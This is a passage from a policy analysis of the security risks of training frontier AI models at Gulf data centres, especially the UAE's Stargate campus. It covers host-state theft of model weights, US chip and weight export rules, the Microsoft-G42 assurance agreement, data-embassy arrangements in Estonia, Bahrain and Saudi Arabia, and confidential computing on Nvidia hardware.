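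The UAE has already given up some Chinese technology to get those chips. G42 said in 2023 that it would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied its servers, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and a White House adviser called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024). But the break with China may be incomplete. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that G42's holdings in Chinese companies had passed to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that the same national security adviser oversees. Chinese companies also still run networks and data centers elsewhere in the Gulf, and The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) calls the shift towards the United States fragile.

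G42's change of suppliers shows that American pressure works when officials can see the result. It also makes a stolen model less likely to go straight to China. But it provides little evidence about whether the UAE would copy a model for its own use.

The UAE may not need to steal a model that it can use legally. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, covering subjects from government permits to the investments of the state fund Mubadala, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds are also discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor in OpenAI would lose money if the company's weights leaked to a competitor.

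But OpenAI can refuse a customer's requests, and either the company or the US government can end the service. An intelligence service that wanted to use a model in secret, or to keep using it during a dispute with the United States, would still have a reason to take the weights.

Countries that depend on the United States have spied on it before. In 1984 and 1985 Jonathan Pollard, an analyst for the US Navy, passed many secret documents to Israel, which relied on American weapons and aid. An American court sentenced him to life in prison, and Israel admitted in 1998 that he had been its agent, but the alliance and the aid continued. A developer should therefore not assume that an allied host would not steal its model weights, although allies with independent courts and a free press would find a theft harder to hide.

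### Why developers want to build abroad

Developers accept these risks mainly to get computing power sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, modelled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries over 12 years and found that the time from approval to running chips mattered more than electricity prices, taxes or construction costs.

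A 100 MW site full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost and are priced about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little.

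Before the war, a typical large project took about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect an AI site first, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments. The two-month lead over the United States is worth only about $90 million at the model's rate. With its other advantages, the UAE was 3.5% ahead overall, or about $350 million per site.

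The war could reverse that lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios:

| | Before the war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay in the UAE | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

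In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. Even that scenario may understate the cost of insurance. One estimate the paper cites put the price of Gulf war cover after the fighting began at $5 million per $100 million insured, five times the scenario's rate. The UAE's plan to split its campus into smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*) would probably add further cost and delay.

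The figures are tentative because the model relies mostly on public data and a 100 MW site is too small for frontier training today. Some American projects are also faster than the national average. For example, OpenAI switched on the first phase of its Stargate site in Texas, with 147 MW of power, in 13 months.

The model can still help a developer decide how much security it can afford. If delay costs about as much in the UAE as in the United States, an eight-month delay for security work would erase the entire advantage an Emirati site had before the war. Following the American rules for secure buildings could easily add that much time. The financial case for training in the UAE is therefore weakest for the work that needs the most protection.

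Some developers may go abroad because they cannot get enough power at home at any price. *The Compute Coalition* cites an estimate that AI data centers will need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, and local opposition to new sites is growing in the United States. The Gulf could meet only part of this demand. Its countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

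### Three positions on training in the Gulf

The US administration, G42 and OpenAI favour building in the UAE under agreed conditions. In their view, the Gulf states will build large AI industries anyway, so the United States should supply the technology while it still leads and ask for security in return. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that American companies could build safeguards and oversight into the infrastructure from the start. The best evidence for this position is that G42 gave up Huawei for Microsoft. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned. That would give Washington more authority over G42, but the company's staff in Abu Dhabi would still have to obey State Security.

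This argument holds only if the conditions are strict. CSET warns that without effective governance the projects could be American in name only. Just Security found that the UAE had made no new security commitments in return for the July 2026 export rule. It also argues that the rule leaves the US government with less legal authority and less knowledge of what happens at Gulf sites.

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supports secure data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but favors keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. Under its proposal, other partners would get enough computing power to run advanced models but not enough to overtake the United States. This would allow inference in Abu Dhabi but probably rule out pretraining a developer's best model there.

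Critics of the Gulf deals want frontier work to stay in the United States or other democracies. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in 2024 that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher on AI chips, said in the same article that the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. Both were mainly worried about China, but their argument applies more strongly to theft by the host, because American investigators would need the host's permission to work there.

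Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept some Gulf sites but object to relying on them heavily. They mention the region's ties to China, its governments' interest in using AI for surveillance, and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers. They would rather spread new capacity across democracies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries. Two of the three also helped write the Just Security article, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.

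Choosing an ally as host can be expensive. In the model, a typical British site takes a year longer than a pre-war Emirati one, and the delay would cost about $550 million per 100 MW. Finland and Canada do better, ranking close behind the United States.

Brookings would decide case by case, based on the workload, the country, who operates the site and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. This allows different rules for a batch of synthetic data than for a complete training run, and for Norway than for the UAE. But Brookings has not yet said which combinations are acceptable. In August 2026 it promised a framework over the following nine months, while developers are already signing contracts. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centers abroad, funds the project.

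### What developers have said

Anthropic has been the most open of the large American developers in opposing large training clusters in the Middle East. It supported the Biden administration's proposed limits on chip exports and called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. In a July 2025 staff memo obtained by Wired, chief executive Dario Amodei explained the company's opposition by arguing that authoritarian governments could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. The same memo said that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its funding round that September. Amodei saw taking Gulf money as less dangerous than placing computing power there, though a large investor can also gain influence.

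In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly talked with the UAE about building data centers, then turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected, according to Transformer. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE a year later, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease for the site, according to the Congressional Research Service, which suggests the war as a possible reason.

In 2024, when Microsoft invested in G42, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area with restricted access for the chips and model weights. Microsoft now holds a minority stake in G42 and is still expanding in the UAE. xAI is the only one of these companies with a reported plan to train in the Gulf, at its Saudi site.

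### Whether the threat of punishment would prevent a secret theft

Supporters of the Gulf deals and their critics disagree partly about deterrence. The UAE has a lot to lose, but only if someone discovers the theft and the United States decides to act. A simple formula shows how these conditions combine:

expected cost to the host = chance of discovery × chance of punishment if discovered × size of the penalty

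Suppose the full penalty for stealing the weights would be $100 billion, the chance of discovery is 20%, and the chance that Washington would then impose the penalty is 25%. The expected cost of theft is $5 billion, so a host that valued the weights at more than that would expect to gain by stealing them, even if it valued them at far less than $100 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the Emirati government knows how it would estimate the real ones.

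Secret copying may be more likely to be discovered than it seems. Project Raven became public because a former member talked to reporters, and US intelligence helped to expose ToTok. The United States also spies on its Emirati partner. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the CIA sent an officer to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. He examined its leadership, partners and security, and later relayed to Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed.

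But the known cases don't indicate how many others stayed secret. Discovery can also come too late for the developer. The public learned of the alleged missile transfer three years after US intelligence did, and a frontier model may lose much of its commercial value in less time.

The risk would also depend on how the host used a stolen model. If G42 sold a service based on it, the developer could compare the two models' answers and notice the resemblance. A small intelligence unit using a copy on its own chips might leave no sign outside the building. Deterrence should therefore work better against commercial use than against spying.

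The public record suggests that the United States would be unlikely to punish the UAE for theft. After Project Raven, American prosecutors penalized three individuals, not the Emirati state. US officials who learned of the alleged transfer to Huawei debated how it should affect cooperation with the UAE. The US government later backed Microsoft's investment in G42, agreed to the campus and relaxed its export rules. Supporters can reply that G42 had to cut its Chinese ties first, so it did face consequences. Both governments also benefit from the relationship. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Washington Post article: "Both sides are too dependent on each other, and neither side can step back." If that is true, the dependence that discourages the UAE from stealing also discourages the United States from punishing it.

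A developer can reasonably count on deterrence to prevent a seizure or a shutdown, which everyone would notice at once, but not to protect the weights of its newest model.

### Whether refusal would push the host toward China

Chinese suppliers could not have replaced American ones in 2025, although supporters of the deals also argue that refusing the Gulf states would send them to China. Just Security cited estimates that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips that year, fewer than the UAE's yearly quota of 500,000 more powerful Nvidia chips. China also needed most of its chips at home.

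Huawei has begun to compete for small projects. In August 2026 it bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips, and the State Department began putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). That many chips is less than half a percent of the UAE's planned yearly quota. The bid shows that China is a real alternative for a modest national data center, but not for a gigawatt campus.

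A Gulf state could still move closer to China without buying its chips, by adopting cheap, openly released Chinese models or letting Chinese companies rent its data centers. The Week sees those models as a challenge to a strategy built on chip sales. The Congressional Research Service thinks that a stronger Iran and doubts about American protection might lead the UAE to depend less on Washington. Those pressures have little to do with where a developer trains its models.

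The argument about China is mostly about access to chips, and a developer can decline to train its best model in Abu Dhabi without denying the UAE any chips. It could still rent data halls there for older models, synthetic data and services to Gulf customers. The UAE might object if it wanted frontier training for prestige or to develop its own engineers. The developer would then have to ask why the UAE cared so much about having the newest weights on its territory.

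## Negotiating licences, assurance agreements and data embassies

A developer placing work in a host country can ask for written promises about how others will treat the site. The home state can attach conditions to an export licence for the chips. Companies or governments can sign an assurance agreement, which sets security duties for the site and ways to check that they are met. The host state can also agree to a data embassy, which is a data center, or part of one, that it treats as subject to another country's law.

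A promise helps only if it binds the people who could do the harm. G42 can promise to keep its own technicians out of a data hall, but it cannot commit State Security to staying out.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporter and the approved buyer | The US Commerce Department | Loss of the licence, fines, prosecution |
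| Assurance agreement | The companies that sign, and governments only if they sign too | The partner company or an outside auditor | Financial penalties, end of the partnership |
| Data embassy treaty | The host state | The guest country | Arbitration, diplomatic retaliation |

### American rules on exporting weights

As of early December 2026, the United States probably has no general licence requirement for sending a frontier model's weights to the UAE, though it had one on paper for almost two years. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and, under a new category called 4E091, the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

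That threshold would have left early checkpoints uncontrolled. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model, processing 20 million tokens every ten seconds, would have needed about 48 days to reach the threshold.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models in countries with a higher risk of diversion. BIS told cloud companies that helping to train such a model for a company based in certain countries should be treated as a red flag. If the rule had been enforced, it might have made securing weights at some foreign sites a legal duty.

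Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to remove it. Many accounts had treated the announcement as a repeal. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking exports of weights against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

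BIS has formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). This is an investor newsletter, but it fits with the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which describes a chip rule that took effect on November 19, restored older licence requirements and added five countries, with an exemption for American companies there. Gayed mentions the same exemption, so the repeal was probably part of the November rule. A replacement seems unlikely, because a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that the administration had dropped its plan for one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

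A developer's lawyers should check whether 4E091 is still on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled goods, software and technology. If it has been removed, weights still fall under older limits on particular users and uses, such as companies on American blacklists and work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, so a developer could lose the freedom to send weights abroad at short notice. None of these limits sets a security standard for a training site in Abu Dhabi, so the developer would have to obtain one by contract.

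### Licences for the chips

The United States has influenced security at Gulf sites mainly through its control over chip exports. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor them. Just Security estimates that each company's full allotment would fill a data center of about 100 MW. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

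The conditions are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether they protect a tenant's weights or only keep the chips away from China. The penalties are heavy, at least on paper. American law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and 35,000 chips cost well over $1 billion, at several million dollars for a rack of 72.

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring such licences for many buyers in the UAE. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, still requires a licence for advanced chips but exempts a list of approved recipients.

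| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | Ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
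| Other companies | No | They can apply to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days |

Anthropic, which has opposed large training clusters in the region, is not on the list. Khazna, the G42 company building Stargate UAE, is not on it either, and it cannot inherit approval from G42 because the rule extends approval to subsidiaries only for American companies. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved, so a developer should find out which company will formally receive the chips.

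The rule could help a developer secure its site because it lets the eight American companies import certain security equipment, such as thermal cameras, without applying for individual licences. This exemption does not cover G42 or Core42.

### Whether the security conditions fell away

Just Security and Morgan Lewis describe the July rule differently. Just Security says that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers no longer apply because they were part of the licences. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises exporters, stresses that the rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the UAE. Companies outside the list still need a licence, and approved companies must still obey the general bans on certain users and uses.

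Morgan Lewis is right about who qualifies, but Just Security has the better case on what approved companies have to do. The second question matters more for Stargate UAE, because G42, Oracle and OpenAI all qualify. The list's entries for G42 and Core42 carry no security or reporting conditions. Conditions may still apply to chips that G42 bought under the earlier licences, but only a first batch of unknown size had reached it by July. New chips could be installed in the same building without those conditions.

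G42 still has a reason to keep its security measures. Its approval expires in four months, and the rule requires it and Core42 to reapply if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS has not defined the phrase. When they reapply, Washington could make renewal depend on protecting American developers' weights. A developer that wants this condition should ask for it now because, unlike Washington, it has no right to reopen the question later.

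BIS has since dealt with part of the Chinese problem. BIS (2026) announced the November rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Data centers now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. This makes a Chinese tenant on the campus less likely, but it does not protect an American tenant's weights from the Emirati government.

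Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment in July, so Washington can still attach conditions to shipments to Humain. That may not last, because Just Security expects the Saudis to ask for a similar arrangement and Morgan Lewis thinks the UAE rule will be the template for other partners. A developer planning a Saudi site should therefore also write any licence condition it relies on into its own contract.

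### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

The best-known assurance agreement accompanied Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024. The companies described it as binding and said it gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about secure and responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London. He argued that Microsoft would not have to depend on Emirati courts and could collect from G42's assets in other countries.

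This is an advantage over an ordinary lease under Emirati law because G42 does business around the world, and most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention. G42's closeness to the state also helps. A heavy penalty would fall on a company that the national security adviser controls, so he would have a reason to restrain other Emirati agencies.

But the full text is not public, and neither is the size of the penalties. The American officials who pressed for the agreement were mainly worried about China, and it may not cover spying by the UAE. Only Microsoft can use its rights under the agreement, so OpenAI or any other developer would have to negotiate its own. That contract should also require G42 to pay if it breaks the agreement on the state's orders. Otherwise, G42 could argue that a secret order from State Security excused it, since companies commonly escape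 liability when the law prevents them from keeping a promise.

### Who holds G42's logs

G42 keeps controlled American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). G42 describes this as a "gold standard" that it developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. The RTE includes access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and separation between users. The controls follow principles in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures.

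The company plans to add a "Common Operating Picture", a continuous record of where the chips are, who controls them and which uses are authorized. It also intends to use cryptography to track its clusters' work down to individual tokens. G42 presents the system as a model for other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

A location record can show that no chips have gone to China, as can the count of server racks that David Sacks had in mind. Logs of who entered a hall or connected to a server could reveal an attack on the weights, if the right people can read them. G42 has not explained who will hold its logs, who can change them or whether a tenant will receive a copy. It promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed to an occasional meeting.

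If only G42 holds the logs, the developer would have to ask G42 for the evidence after a break-in by an Emirati agency, and G42 could remove entries or fail to record some. G42 could also use token counts to follow a tenant's training runs, as it could with its load sensors.

The developer should ask for each log entry to be sent, as it is written, to its own servers in the home state and to an inspector whom both governments accept. Each entry can include a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later deletion could be detected. G42 could keep a smaller set of records showing where the chips are and which company uses them. If BIS needs to know what work a tenant does, the tenant can report it directly to BIS. These records would not show an intruder who avoided every sensor.

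### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia created the first data embassy after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. It wanted copies of essential state records somewhere an attacker could not easily destroy them. In June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, which agreed to provide space in a data center. *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), a Luxembourg parliamentary document, contains the treaty and the government's explanation of it.

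The treaty makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg cannot search them or seize anything in them, and its police, soldiers, judges and other officials may enter only with Estonia's approval. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data have the status of state archives. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send material by diplomatic courier. If the two countries disagree, three arbitrators decide, and their ruling is final.

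These terms would be far better for a developer than ordinary Emirati law, but several details would cause trouble at a training site:

- Officials may presume approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective action. On a campus that Iran might attack, real emergencies could be common, and a host that wanted to get in could invent one.
- The immunity covers equipment that Estonia owns. If G42 owned the chips at Stargate UAE, a treaty with the same wording would not protect them.
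- No individual receives any immunity. The host could leave the data hall alone and detain the technician who runs it.
- If one side refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the other must wait three months from its request before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to step in. A thief could copy the weights in 80 seconds on a fast link.

Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice. A developer would want at least that much notice, because a large new data center takes about two years to build in the United States.

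The Luxembourg government also explains that, despite its popular name, the site is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the main treaty on embassies, does not apply to it. Estonia's protection comes entirely from the 2017 treaty and the two countries' willingness to honour it. Both belong to the European Union and NATO, which gives them courts and allies to appeal to. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, doubts that the model works without this support. She calls the model "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control", and notes that it also depends on the private companies that supply the equipment. Estonia's project relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia.

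### Bahrain's law and G42's offer

Unlike Estonia's treaty, which protects a government, Bahrain's law explicitly covers private foreign companies. Under the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), content that a foreign customer stores with a cloud provider in Bahrain is subject only to the courts, authorities and laws of the customer's own country. "Content" includes any computational results the customer derives from the service, so it would probably include weights trained there.

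The law leaves large gaps for a developer worried about the host state. It does not make the building inviolable or forbid officials to inspect the machines. A provider that receives an order from a foreign court must send a copy to Bahrain's attorney general, so the host would learn of an American court order about the site. The law covers only data centers and countries that Bahrain's cabinet has designated. Lawyers who examined it some time after mid-2019 found that the cabinet had designated none (Fawcett, Jhala and Osman, in *Diplomatic immunity for data*). A developer would have to check whether that has changed. The cabinet can withdraw a designation, after which the protection lasts only 120 days.

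The UAE company G42 has begun offering "digital embassies", in which foreign governments would store data in its facilities under their own laws, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). A company cannot exempt anyone from its country's police powers, so the offer gives little protection unless the UAE backs it with a treaty or law, and even then G42 would run the building.

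### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has published the most ambitious plan. Its telecom and technology regulator issued a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until mid-May. The draft would create three kinds of "hub", each of which could be a whole data center or a clearly separated part of one.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government | An operator that both states approve | A Saudi company |
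| Whose data it holds | That government's | The operator's own or its subscribers' | The company's customers' |
| Treaty needed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law that applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customers' content, the law of the customer's country |
| Protection from entry | Immunities set by the treaty, except in emergencies | Unclear | None specified |

A virtual hub would be the easiest to obtain, because a private customer would not need its government to negotiate a treaty. It would also give the least protection, because a Saudi company would control the machines. Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing a customer's content might be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. An official could decide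 that hosting a frontier model with strong hacking skills meets that test.

An extended hub looks more promising for an AI developer because an operator could use one for its own hosting, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Lawyers disagree about the details. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, describes extended hubs as hosting data for the guest country, which might exclude a company's private training run. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reports that the rules for private hubs would also apply to extended ones unless the parties agreed otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording too vague to establish whether the immunities would carry over. An American developer would want the treaty to settle both points explicitly.

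The Saudi cabinet could end an agreement for any of the three kinds of hub to protect the kingdom's safety, security or sovereignty, or if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. The draft also provides that nothing in it may prejudice the kingdom's safety, security or sovereignty. A Saudi official could therefore argue that security outweighed even a promise not to enter.

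Lawyers also describe the period after termination differently. Pinsent Masons reports that the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days. Al Tamimi & Company says that period applies to virtual hubs, while the treaty would set the period for the other hubs. A developer could easily move its data and erase its drives in 120 days, but it could not replace a large cluster.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the draft. In January 2026 Semafor described it as not yet law, as did CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, which was online in May. Nobody seems to have reported its passage since. A developer cannot rely on the draft's protections but could use it as a starting point in negotiations.

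### Whether a private developer can get immunity

Under existing and proposed arrangements, a private developer cannot get protection from entry by host officials without its own government's help. Bahrain's law covers companies but does not keep officials out of buildings, while Estonia's treaty does keep them out but protects a state. The Saudi extended hub might protect a company's site from entry, but only if the United States signed a treaty with Saudi Arabia.

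The United States could negotiate such a treaty with the UAE. The simplest version would copy Estonia's, with the US government leasing the data halls and owning the machines. OpenAI or another developer would then work inside an American government site. A less drastic version would make the developer's halls protected premises, whoever owned the chips, and give the developer's key staff immunity from arrest for their official work.

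Either version has drawbacks for the developer. The Saudi draft would make the guest country guarantee that its operators follow the law and good security practice, and the UAE could reasonably ask for the same. The US government would then have to supervise the site and might want its own access. The UAE would give up police powers over part of an industrial campus, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as a share of the computing power or a permanent exemption for G42. It could also refuse. The UAE already has most of the chip access it wanted, so the US has less to offer than it had in 2025.

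### Whether the host would keep its promise

The US embassy in Moscow had stronger legal protection than any data embassy has. The Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention, which makes embassies inviolable, but its intelligence service still used implants in the embassy's typewriters to read what was typed on them for about eight years. The treaty gave the Americans the right to complain, but they could not use it until they found the implants.

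Like deterrence in general, an agreement with the host state works best against actions the state would have to take openly, such as sending police to the site or ordering G42 to hand over a server. If one of the state's agents secretly copied the model weights, that would also break the agreement, but no arbitrator could act until somebody noticed.

Supporters of assurance agreements can reply that a good agreement makes discovery more likely. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, open servers, compare parts with their records and ask why a camera was off. Without an agreement, they might not be allowed into the site. An agreement can also commit both governments in advance to a response, which makes it harder for officials to overlook a theft to protect the wider relationship.

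In the invented example used earlier to illustrate deterrence, theft had an expected cost to the host of $5 billion. An agreement that doubled the chances of both discovery and punishment would raise that to $20 billion. If the host used a method that inspectors could not detect, only the chance of punishment would double, and the expected cost would be $10 billion. A state that badly wanted the model might still go ahead.

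Theft is also hard to prove. Suppose an inspector finds that a server was opened at night and that the log has a gap of 40 minutes. The cause might be theft or a careless repair, and an arbitrator would probably not order G42 to pay billions of dollars on such evidence. The developer should therefore avoid a contract that requires it to prove theft. The contract can instead list events that count as breaches in themselves, such as a missing drive, an unexplained gap in the logs or a refused inspection. G42 would then have to pay or accept a shutdown even if nobody established what happened during the gap.

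### Clauses worth insisting on

Some promises have value only if the host government makes them, so the developer needs at least a contract with the local operator and an agreement between its home state and the host state.

| Clause | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| No agency of the host, including its intelligence services, will seek the weights, keys, code or logs | Host state |
| Officials enter only with the developer's consent; in an emergency, the developer's staff go with them and may shut down the machines first | Host state |
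| Every legal demand about the site goes to the developer's head office, and local staff may report any order they receive | Host state |
| The host will not detain or deport key staff over their work at the site without first telling the home state | Host state |
| The developer owns everything in the machines' memory and drives, and preferably the machines | Local operator |
| The developer receives original logs immediately; the local operator receives only what it needs | Local operator, both governments |
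| Home-state inspectors can visit without warning and hold visas in advance | Host state, local operator |
| Listed security failures count as a breach without proof of theft | Local operator, both governments |
| The local operator pays even if its government ordered the breach | Local operator |
| Disputes go to arbitration abroad, with a deposit already held outside the host country | Local operator |
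| Chip deliveries stop automatically after a serious breach until inspectors are satisfied | Both governments |
| A site approved for inference or older models cannot take on frontier training without a new security review | Home state, developer |
| The developer may erase its data at any time and has 24 months to leave | Host state, local operator |

The clause on legal demands would probably be the hardest to get, because the UAE would have to let its own residents reveal secret security orders to a foreign company, which could be a crime under the cybercrime law. If the government refuses, the developer should assume in its security plan that local staff cannot warn it, and give them no access to weights or keys.

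Stopping chip deliveries would hurt the host most while the campus is still growing. Once the campus has all the chips it needs, the threat weakens until the next generation of hardware arrives. The deposit should therefore grow as the campus fills. It could not cover the full value of a frontier model, but even a few billion dollars held in London or New York would be easier to collect than damages from an Emirati company.

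A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs a lease, because the UAE wants well-known American tenants and the developer can still walk away. OpenAI had not signed a lease for Stargate UAE as of September. The UAE's response to a developer's demands would also be evidence of its intentions. It could have ordinary reasons to reject immunity for foreign staff or a limit on its police, but would have more trouble explaining an objection to an American inspector checking the serial numbers in a server against a list.

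## Encrypting computation on hardware the host can touch

An agreement can forbid the host to copy the weights, but the developer would be safer if a copy were useless. Confidential computing is meant to ensure this with processor features that keep data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, so that whoever runs the machine cannot read it.

Encrypting stored data is a separate, much older protection that keeps a thief from reading a drive pulled out of a server. But the server has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and on an ordinary machine an administrator can then copy them from memory. Computing directly on encrypted numbers is possible but far too slow for training a large model. Confidential computing instead does the work inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect "data-in-use", the term in the industry definition quoted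 in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). When a local operator such as G42 says its servers use encryption, the developer should ask whether this covers memory or only drives and network traffic.

### How it would protect a training job

An AI server pairs its AI chips, called GPUs, with an ordinary processor, the CPU, which loads data and gives the GPUs their instructions. Each has its own memory, and the weights may pass through both. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to load a secret model onto such a server. Adapted to a training job in Abu Dhabi, the steps would be:

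1. In the United States, the developer encrypts the weights, code and training data. It keeps the keys on a key server there, with a list of digital fingerprints of the firmware and software it has approved.
2. When a server in Abu Dhabi starts, its CPU sets up a protected area of memory and takes a fingerprint of the software loaded there. The GPUs start in a protected mode of their own.
3. The CPU and GPUs produce signed reports of what they are and what they are running. Each chip signs with a secret key of its own, which the manufacturer has certified. This step is called attestation.
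4. The key server checks the signatures, partly through services that Nvidia and Intel run, and compares the fingerprints with its list.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
6. The server decrypts the weights there and starts training. The chips encrypt whatever passes between the CPU and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another.
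7. The server encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to a drive.

If this works, an operator who controls all the other software in the building cannot read the weights or replace the training program, because an altered program would have a different fingerprint and would not receive the key. The operator can still stop the job. NVIDIA also warns that the scheme does not fix flaws in the program, and that the developer has to protect network traffic and storage separately.

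### What Nvidia's chips cover

| Generation | CPU memory | GPU memory | Links between GPUs | Largest protected unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD CPU | Closed to the host's software, but not encrypted | Not encrypted | One server |
| Blackwell | The same in eight-GPU servers | Protected; accounts differ on encryption | Encrypted | Eight GPUs, with support for 72-GPU racks added in October 2026 |
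| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected, with Nvidia's own Vera CPU | Protected | Encrypted | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

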